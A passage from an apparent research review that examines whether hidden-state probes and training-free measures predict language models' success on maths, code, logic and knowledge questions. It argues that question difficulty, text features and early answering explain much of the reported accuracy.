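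Zhu and colleagues called a question easy if the model answered it correctly all three times it tried, and hard otherwise. They compared their method with five others: asking the model to rate the difficulty, measuring the consistency of its sampled answers, asking another language model, and fine-tuning the model to judge difficulty in two different ways. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, their method had an AUROC of 0.93 on science questions, while the best alternative reached 0.78. On maths problems with images, the figures were 0.86 and 0.79.

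The advantage almost disappeared on GSM8K, where the method reached 0.673 and the best alternative 0.656. With a second model, InternVL3-8B, both scored 0.676. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the question text alone, which could have learned which topics or formats the model tends to get wrong. This omission matters most on the science questions, where the reported advantage is large.

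### Predicting whether code will work

Programming tasks suit this research because automatic tests can check the answers. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The model's first attempt passed the tests for about 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which attempts would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

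Longer problem statements tend to be harder, and prompt length alone reached 0.657. To remove its influence from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the vector's 2,560 entries, predicting the entry from prompt length, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained still reached 0.842, so length accounts for only a small part of the result.

It is a weak baseline, though, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench show. They predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass:

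| Model | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Word frequencies were a far better predictor than length for the first three models, and slightly better than the hidden states for DeepSeek's model. If the same held for Qwen3-4B, most of Di Cicco's score of 0.881 could come from the vocabulary of the task. He also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need long programs.

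### More reasoning, weaker probes

Most surprisingly, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that as GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. If this held generally, probes would become less useful as models reasoned more.

The two pairs of numbers do not describe the same problems, however. The accuracies are for MATH alone, while the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. These are the separate results under majority voting, along with those for AMC, which the average leaves out:

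| Dataset (test problems) | Accuracy, low to high effort | Linear probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 to 0.855 | 0.771 to 0.783 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 to 0.680 | 0.670 to 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 to 0.375 | 0.602 to 0.339 |
| AMC (2,975) | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 to 0.691 | 0.692 to 0.625 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, the probe did not get worse. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where GPT-OSS-20B at high effort failed only two of the 30 problems. Two failures and 28 successes make 56 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.375 means that the probe ranked 21 of them correctly. A different score on either failed problem could change the AUROC substantially.

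AMC gives much better evidence of a decline, because the model still failed nearly 500 of the AMC test problems at high effort. The correlation with the success rate fell there too, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high.

One possible reason is that a more accurate model gives the probe fewer failures to learn from. If accuracy was similar on the 640 AMC training problems, about 250 of them were failures at low effort but only about 100 at high effort. MATH, with 6,000 training problems, would still have about 480 failures at high effort, which would explain why its probe held up. Higher accuracy also makes the five-sample labels less informative. When the model solves most problems in all five samples, those problems get the same label, and much of the remaining variation is luck. Training the probes on equal numbers of failures at each setting would show how much the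 number of failures matters.

Another possible explanation is that when a model reasons at length, its success depends more on what it does after reading the prompt, such as trying several approaches and catching its own mistakes. TF-IDF also got worse on AMC, which fits both this explanation and the shortage of failures. A change in the hidden states can't explain that decline, because TF-IDF does not use them.

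Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal may remain in the hidden states in a form that a linear probe can't read. At high effort, their small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe. But all of this gain comes from AIME, where the network scored 0.858 and there were only two failures. The network scored 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K, both worse than the linear probe. Its correlation with the success rate on AMC also fell from 0.44 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort. The evidence for a hidden non-linear signal is therefore very weak.

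Human difficulty was about as easy to decode at high effort as at low effort, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.84. But it became less relevant to what the model would get wrong, and the correlation between the probe's prediction of the model's difficulty and the human scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that students find hard, including many that it reliably solved, so a long chain was often a sign that the problem was hard for people rather than that the model was about to fail.

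## Whether a line of reasoning is going right

A probe on the pre-generation activation cannot detect a mistake the model hasn't made yet. Once the model starts writing, it computes new hidden states for every token, which could contain information about how the attempt is going. Reasoning models are well suited to testing this because they write long chains of thought and often propose several answers before settling on one.

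A model's attempt at a problem can go right or wrong in several senses. Suppose the correct answer is 56, and the model writes "7 × 8 = 54", then "wait", and corrects itself. The step and the intermediate answer were wrong, but the attempt was recoverable and its final answer was right. Researchers have built probes and other scores for each of these four properties, and success with one does not imply success with another. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, study single steps and compare a model's awareness of a wrong step to the "feeling of error" that psychologists describe in human reasoning.

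### Answers along the way

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes to predict whether intermediate answers were correct in six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and labelled it right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into a neighbour that had one, so every chunk had one labelled answer.

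The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. Zhang and colleagues tried linear probes and small neural networks, and chose the smallest of the ten most accurate on validation data. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into bands of similar confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence is off by five percentage points on average.

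These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1. The columns are the test problems, and each cell shows the AUROC, then the ECE. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
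| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on one of the two easier maths sets works about as well on the other. The probe trained on logic ranks maths answers better than it ranks logic answers. On AIME, it matches the 0.80 scored by a probe trained on AIME itself, but its confidence is off by 31 points.

Differences in how often the model is right probably explain much of this poor calibration. In the MATH training data, 77% of the intermediate answers were right, but the reported precision and recall imply that only about 12% were right on the AIME test problems. A probe that has learned the higher rate will be overconfident on AIME even if it ranks the answers well.

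Zhang and colleagues say their probes have AUROCs above 0.7 and ECEs below 0.1 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Their tables are a little less favourable, with an AUROC of 0.67 for logic in this model and ECEs as high as 0.13 on MATH and 0.14 on AIME across all six models. The AIME figures are also imprecise. The best result, an AUROC above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen, comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems.

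Zhang and colleagues tested how early the signal appears by training a probe on the end of every paragraph in a chunk to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% at the answer. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower at the 95% mark. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. They conclude that the hidden states encode whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it.

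The evidence for that early signal is weaker than it looks. The reported precision and recall suggest that about 70% of the test answers were right, so labeling every answer right would have matched the probe's accuracy halfway through the chunk. Accuracy may understate the probe's performance, because its training adjusts for the imbalance between right and wrong answers, and the AUROC also rose as the answer approached. However, the model gave about six intermediate answers per problem, and phrases like "double-check" suggest that many repeated an earlier one. At the start of such a chunk, a probe could predict whether the coming answer would be right by judging the earlier answer.

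Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family as their reasoning model. They suggest that training on long chains of reasoning strengthens the signal. The difference could also come from the amount of data, since the reasoning model's 1,000 training problems produced 6,259 labelled chunks, while the chat model produced only one labelled answer per problem.

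Their study has no baseline that uses the text of the reasoning. It needs one because a model that keeps backtracking is probably going wrong, and the backtracking is visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline for two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard maths problems. It uses eleven features of the text, including how often the model verifies or backtracks, how long its sentences are and where the final answer appears. The probe, a small network that reads hidden states from each step in turn, reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models in predicting whether the final answer was right. The text features reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

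The probe's advantage is probably real, since the confidence intervals exclude zero, but it is smaller than 0.05, the minimum difference Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved the prediction. So the hidden states contained some information about success that these features missed, but the text alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's performance.

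### Measures without labels

Training a probe takes thousands of labelled answers. Training-free measures avoid the need for these labels by computing a confidence score directly from the model's states or output probabilities. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such measures, based on how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

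They first average the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer, separately at each layer. This gives a path h_0, h_1, …, h_L from the input to the last layer. For each pair of neighbouring layers, M_l is the distance between h_l and h_(l+1), and A_l is the angle between them. The simpler measure, CoE-R, is

CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ [ M_l / M(h_0, h_L) − A_l / A(h_0, h_L) ]

where M(h_0, h_L) and A(h_0, h_L) are the distance and angle between the two ends of the path. A path that wanders far from a straight line gets a high score, and one that keeps changing direction gets a low one. Suppose a path in two dimensions runs from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1). Each step has length 1 and turns by 45°, while the ends are 1.41 apart at an angle of 90°, so CoE-R is 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. If the middle point is (2, 2) instead, the angles stay the same but the steps are longer, and CoE-R rises to 1.08.

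The other measure, CoE-C, treats each pair (M_l, A_l) as an arrow with length M_l and direction A_l, averages the arrows and takes the length of the average. An unusual value at one layer affects CoE-C less.

Wang and colleagues took the idea that right answers take longer detours from the psychology of fast and slow thinking; the mathematics doesn't require it. They then observed in Qwen2-7B that right answers did tend to have longer steps and smaller angles. They tested the measures on whole answers from seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On maths, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the best of ten existing methods. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, it averaged 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 for the best of the ten. The ten methods did not include answer length, which could influence a measure that averages over all the answer's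 tokens.

CoE-R and CoE-C don't need labels, but someone without labels would have no way to tell which of the two to trust. On maths problems with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-C scored 0.77, while CoE-R scored 0.38, which means CoE-R ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

### Scoring single steps

Ma and colleagues tested whether measures like these work on single steps. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems in numbered steps. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and MinervaMATH, which contains university and olympiad problems. Labelling thousands of steps by hand would be expensive, so they labelled them with a process reward model, a separate model trained to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct.

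Four of their six measures use only the model's output probabilities. The most important is entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Ma and colleagues averaged entropy over the tokens of a step and took the reciprocal, so that steps where the model is more confident score higher. The other three measures based on token probabilities are the average probability of the most likely token, a version of perplexity based on the same token, and the change in entropy since the previous step. The remaining two, CoE-R and CoE-C, use the hidden states of one step at a time.

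These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The correlations are Spearman correlations with the reward model's scores:

| Measure | Correlation, GSM8K | Correlation, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Likeliest token | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Change in entropy | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
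| CoE-R | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| CoE-C | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Entropy has the highest correlation on both datasets, and it also led on MinervaMATH. CoE-C has the best AUROC, even though it hardly correlates with the reward.

The step counts help explain this. For the correlations, Ma and colleagues left out steps that the reward model did not clearly rate as correct or wrong, which left 1,127 correct steps and only 17 wrong ones on GSM8K. If entropy had ranked all 17 last but been unrelated to reward among the correct steps, the correlation would have been about 0.04. Most of the 0.52 must therefore come from small differences in reward among steps rated correct. The AUROC is more relevant because it compares correct steps with wrong ones, including some of those left out of the correlations. But for GSM8K it probably rests on only 54 wrong steps, since the published false-alarm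 rates are all multiples of 1/54.

Entropy's lead doesn't extend to the other models either. CoE-C had the best AUROC in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and entropy in the other two. No measure's AUROC exceeded 0.72, so even the best would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

The title's claim that language models have "intrinsic meta-cognition" goes further than these results. Entropy was the best measure by correlation on Qwen2.5-7B, but any system that assigns probabilities to its next token has an entropy, whether or not it represents anything about its own correctness. In Nelson and Narens's terms, researchers can find evidence of uncertainty in the output probabilities even if no information reaches a meta-level. CoE-C is somewhat better support because it uses the hidden states, but researchers also compute it from outside the model.

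The labels are another weakness. The reward model belongs to the same Qwen family as one of the tested models, so some of the agreement may reflect text that is difficult for both models. Ma and colleagues checked the labels by using the same six measures to choose among sampled solutions. The measure that did best on the step labels was also best for choosing solutions in only one of the nine combinations.

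### Adjusting a step's score by later steps

Ma and colleagues also proposed a way to improve all six measures, which they call MIRA (Markovian Intrinsic Reward Adjustment). The idea is that a step's quality shows partly in what follows from it, so each step's score should include the scores of later steps:

Q_i = s_i + γ · Q_(i+1)

Here s_i is the original score of step i and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. A softmax then divides each e^(Q_i) by the sum of e^(Q_j) over all steps, which turns the Q values into positive numbers that add up to 1.

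If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and γ is 1, the last step has Q = 0.8, the middle one 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the first 0.9 + 1.3 = 2.2. From first to last, the softmax gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The middle step looked the most doubtful before the adjustment, but now the last one does.

This would happen whatever the steps contained. With γ = 1, Q_i exceeds Q_(i+1) by exactly s_i, so if all the scores are positive, the adjusted ranking within a solution is the order of the steps. Three identical scores of 0.5, for example, would become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A smaller γ weakens this effect, and the effect need not occur with CoE-R or the change in entropy, because those scores can be negative.

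One of Ma and colleagues' own examples shows the pattern. In a nine-step solution by Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the likeliest token moves up and down between 0.75 and 0.95. The adjusted scores never rise, and fall from 1.00 at the first step to 0.67 at the last, which happens to be the wrong one. (These values match γ = 1 and a sigmoid of Q rather than the softmax, but the sigmoid preserves the order too.)

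If errors tend to come late, position alone can raise the AUROC. MIRA raised it in 68.5% of the 54 combinations of model, dataset and measure. The largest and most consistent gains were for Qwen2.5-7B, where entropy went from 0.58 to 0.66 on MATH500 and from 0.53 to 0.65 on MinervaMATH. On MATH500, the six measures ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 before the adjustment and from 0.60 to 0.66 after it. Measures this different would be expected to converge if the adjusted scores depended mostly on position. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, MIRA lowered the AUROC of all six. Applying MIRA to identical scores for every step would show how much position contributes, but the comparison doesn't include this baseline.

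### Finding the step that ruined an attempt

Subhnil and colleagues did compare probes with a rule based on position. They define the step that ruins an attempt by what the model can still achieve. If V_t is the probability that the model reaches a right answer when it continues from step t, the best value still reachable in that attempt is

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

The attempt is lost at the first step where V*_t falls to 0.1 or below. If the values after successive steps are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, the attempt is lost at the fifth step, not the third, because the chance of success recovers after the dip to 0.25. The researchers estimated each V_t by sampling 4 to 16 continuations, usually from every second step.

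Some failed attempts are lost before the first step because the model hardly ever solves the problem. Others are near misses, where the chance of success stays above 0.1 to the end. The rest are lost partway, typically about 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

The positional rule predicts that the fatal step lies at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the fatal step failed to beat this rule in all 10 runs, although an average of five such probes beat it under one of two training schemes. On the 8-billion model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only one type of probe, and it did worse than the rule in every run.

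The result applies to these probes rather than to hidden states in general. For about half the attempts, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step, and labels based on so few continuations are noisy. There was also a faint signal in the larger model, where the probe for final correctness gave the fatal step a lower score than other steps in similar positions.

The same probe missed many failures. For the larger model, it scored 81% of the attempts that were lost partway at 0.5 or higher, but only 47% of the near misses. Perhaps a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer, as with Milne's birth year and the trivia probe. But another probe on the same hidden states, trained on the estimated chances of success, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so which kind appears more alarming depends on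 the probe's training.

A chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer can also contain hidden states that lead to the right one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests this on GSM8K by copying one token's hidden state from the chain into a second run, in which the model must answer immediately.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the experiment to 25 tasks. Only 17% of the copied states produced a right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes predicted which states would produce one, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, and a probe trained on one task usually did better than chance on another. Llama almost never answers multistep arithmetic problems correctly without writing out its reasoning, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on that task.

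## Whether the signal is about the model or about the question

Most of the probes in the earlier sections were evaluated by AUROC on sets of questions that differ in difficulty. On such a set, a score that depends only on the question can rank most right answers above most wrong ones, as with the famous and obscure towns. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a model monitors itself. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) states this argument exactly and measures how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce.

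### What a pooled AUROC measures

The two attempts in each pair behind an AUROC, one right and one wrong, are either at the same problem or at different problems. The pooled AUROC over all the pairs therefore splits into two parts:

pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts address the same problem. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on the other pairs.

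Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of two problems, and gets 9 right on the first and 1 right on the second. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. In 9 pairs both attempts are at the first problem, and in another 9 both are at the second, so λ is 0.18. Now suppose every attempt at the first problem scores 1 and every attempt at the second scores 0. All 18 same-problem pairs are ties, so the within part is 0.50. In 81 of the other 82 pairs, the right attempt is at the first problem and the wrong one is at the second, so the score ranks them correctly. The between part is 81/82, or 0.99, and the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.90.

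No one can use that score to tell which attempt at the first problem failed. Someone who saw only the 0.90 would still think the score was good at detecting mistakes.

Many studies record only one attempt per problem. In that case λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC does not measure whether a probe can separate successful from failed attempts at the same problem. Such a study can only compare its probe with a question-only baseline. Within-problem evaluation needs several attempts per problem, including both successes and failures.

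Within-problem evaluation separates information about the attempt from information about the problem, but it does not show whether a problem is hard for this model in particular or for any model. Finding that out requires comparing models. The success rates in the example, 0.9 and 0.1, depend on the model as well as the problems, and another model might have the opposite rates.

### Predicting an attempt from the other attempts

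Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, at 91,573 maths problems. Each attempt's score was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 1 or 0.

This proxy had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or any of the reasoning. The published probes that Bulut lists have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. The proxy reached 0.917 on 64 hard science questions, each attempted 256 times by Llama-3.3-70B.

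The proxy is even at a disadvantage, because leaving an attempt out of its own score removes a success from the score of a right attempt but not from the score of a wrong one. In the two-problem example, the right attempts at the first problem would score 8/9 and the wrong one 9/9. The proxy would rank every same-problem pair backwards, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.81 instead of 0.90.

These numbers show that difficulty could produce the published results, but they don't prove that it did. The proxy also counts anything shared by attempts at the same problem as difficulty. For example, an error in the answer key would make every correct attempt at a problem look wrong. Nobody could compute the proxy for a new question, because it needs the results of earlier attempts.

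### An early probe, tested within problems

The direct test is to take a probe that works across problems and apply it to different attempts at the same problem. Joey David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting the outcome from the first four tokens of reasoning, using one attempt per problem. Bulut rebuilt that probe with public data containing 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. He ran the stored text through a compressed copy of the model to recover its hidden states, then trained a probe on the states of the last four tokens.

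After four tokens of reasoning, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, about the same as David's. Bulut then tested it within each of the 22 problems that had enough of both successes and failures, using all 256 attempts at each. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). He repeated the test at nine later points, up to 512 tokens, and found no difference from chance at any of them. Nearly all the probe detected was which problem the model was working on.

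The pooled AUROC also fell, to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut concludes that the last tokens carry information from the prompt that fades as the model writes. He suggests that this also explains why the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues got worse at higher reasoning effort, but it can't, because those probes used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

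A probe trained on pooled data might fail to pick up information about the attempt because differences between problems are so much larger. Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state from the states of its attempts and training a new probe on what was left. On problems outside the training data, the new probe scored 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and 0.52 to 0.54 after that. So the hidden states contain some information about the attempt, but very little of it carries over from one problem to another.

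He also looked for a signal in each problem separately, and found a strong one in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. The model rarely failed these three problems, which account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. In those attempts the model had apparently answered without reasoning, which was already detectable from its first tokens.

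In a separate experiment with a plan fixed in advance, Bulut ran two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems. A baseline that used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, a few word and symbol counts, and the model's name had an AUROC of 0.83 on test problems. Adding 15 features from the first 512 tokens, including measures of uncertainty and of the hidden states, raised it to 0.85. The interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to 0.17, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

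These findings cover only small models, maths problems and the early part of the reasoning. Bulut did not retest the probes of Zhang and colleagues, which use hidden states at the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning. He predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would substantially weaken their results. Those probes are more likely than a four-token probe to pass these checks, because they are applied after the model has written an answer, and a single chain can contain both right and wrong answers.

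### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a signal that separates answers to the same question. A looped model runs the same layers several times on every token. Kirin gave artificial logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times. Each question lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

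The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of an answer. Kirin left out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens, since a probe could succeed on them by checking the conclusion instead of predicting it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on the first set of questions, while the probabilities of the tokens the model had written gave 0.515.

These are pooled figures, so difficulty could explain them. For a second set, Kirin wrote 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline now reached 0.681, about the same as the 0.683 from the hidden states, a vector of 24,576 numbers. Using both gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain over the baseline, −0.006 to 0.109, just includes zero.

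Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The second set contained 73 such pairs outside the training data, from 43 questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them, and the baseline did so in 52%. Kirin also trained several probes so that every answer could be scored by a probe that had not seen its question. These probes scored the right answer higher in 71% of 237 pairs.

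These are the within-problem results from the two studies:

| Study and task | Model | Tokens of reasoning | Within-problem AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, MATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4 | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) |
| Bulut, MATH, problem averages removed | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 | 0.56 (0.52–0.59) |
| Kirin, logic | Ouro-RLTT | 48 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| Kirin, GSM8K | Ouro-RLTT | 96 | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) |
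| Kirin, logic | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 32 | 0.57 (0.46–0.67) |

The 0.74 result is well above the others but does not contradict them. The logic answers were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens was over a tenth of an answer. Most of the MATH attempts ran past 512 tokens, so four tokens was less than 1% of one. The tasks, models and methods of averaging the hidden states also differed. Kirin's own result on grade-school maths was close to chance.

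The probe's results on the logic questions also fit Bulut's exceptions. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. In those pairs, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 52% in the others. So it mostly detected that the model was about to answer early, and early answers tended to be wrong. On GSM8K, timing hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and neither did the probe. Both researchers noticed the role of haste after seeing their main results, so it needs a new test, but it appeared in two unrelated models.

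Haste is also visible in the text. A word-frequency classifier that saw only the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, slightly more than the probe. The signal therefore concerns the particular attempt and not just the question, but it can be detected without access to the model's internals.

### Predicting one model from another model's states

A signal about a question's difficulty might also reflect what the particular model can do. A student may sense, before she starts an exam question, that it will be hard for her in particular because she missed the lecture. To test for something similar in language models, researchers try to predict one model's success from a different model's hidden states. If these predict success as well as the model's own states do, the test gives no evidence that the model has privileged access to information about its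 own abilities.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and saved each model's hidden state at the last token of each question. They then trained probes to predict, for example, whether Qwen would answer correctly, using Qwen's states, Llama's, Gemma's, or the vectors of a separate embedding model.

On the full test sets, a model's own states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' states did. Gemma's states were slightly better than the other models' states at predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting Qwen's and Llama's success. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from representing questions more informatively rather than from self-knowledge.

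Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so if Llama's states predict whether Llama will succeed, they will usually predict whether Qwen will too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

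On those questions, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but the advantage was small. In a stricter comparison that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. The reported percentages imply that even the own-state probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. The advantage was absent in the early layers and began around layers 10 to 15, as one would expect if it came from each model retrieving its own stored facts.

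The results for maths were different. On MATH, other models' states predicted a model's success as well as its own states did, even on questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, other models' states were usually better predictors, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

The disagreement test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If a probe on Llama's states has learned to use information about whether Llama in particular will succeed, it will be misled about Qwen on the questions where the two models' results differ. This may explain part of the gap on factual questions. But it can only happen if Llama's states contain information particular to Llama, which would itself be a kind of privileged access. Either way, the factual results suggest that each model's states contain a little information specific to that model.

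### Larger models and images

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, studied the same question in two models about ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They trained each model, rather than a probe, to predict both its own success and the other model's on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

When the models could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%. When the models saw only the question, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success. For example, Llama was right 77.6% of the time when trained to predict its own success, and Qwen was right 78.2% of the time when trained to predict Llama's.

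However, Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would do equally well. That accuracy can't show whether either model had found any signal, let alone whether one had privileged access. Comparing AUROCs would be more informative.

The rest of their study gives better evidence that predictions of success carry over between models. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model as a general predictor on the records of eight models, and trained separate predictors on one model's record each. With the answers visible, the general predictor reached an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.865 for Gemma3-27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for the predictors trained only on those models' records. The general predictor had seen eight times as many examples, which may explain some of its lead, but seven eighths of them were about other models.

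*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) looks for self-knowledge about whole kinds of tasks, such as counting objects or reading charts, in models that accept images as well as text. Across 27 open-weight models, 44% of the variation in accuracy comes from some kinds of tasks being harder for all the models, and 36% comes from some models being better at everything. The remaining 20% reflects individual models' strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of tasks, and only this part could reveal privileged access.

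To isolate that part, they use a partial correlation. Let y_a be a model's accuracy on task a, R_a the average accuracy of the other models, and p_a the prediction under test:

y_a = α + β · R_a + e_a

p_a = α′ + β′ · R_a + d_a

The first line predicts the model's accuracy from the other models' results, and e_a is the difference between its actual accuracy and that prediction. For instance, GLM-4.6V-Flash got 52% of visual maths questions right, 5 points below its fitted line, and 76% of searches for small details in large images, 8 points above it. The score is the correlation between d and e across tasks. It is zero for a prediction that only reflects how hard each task is for models in general.

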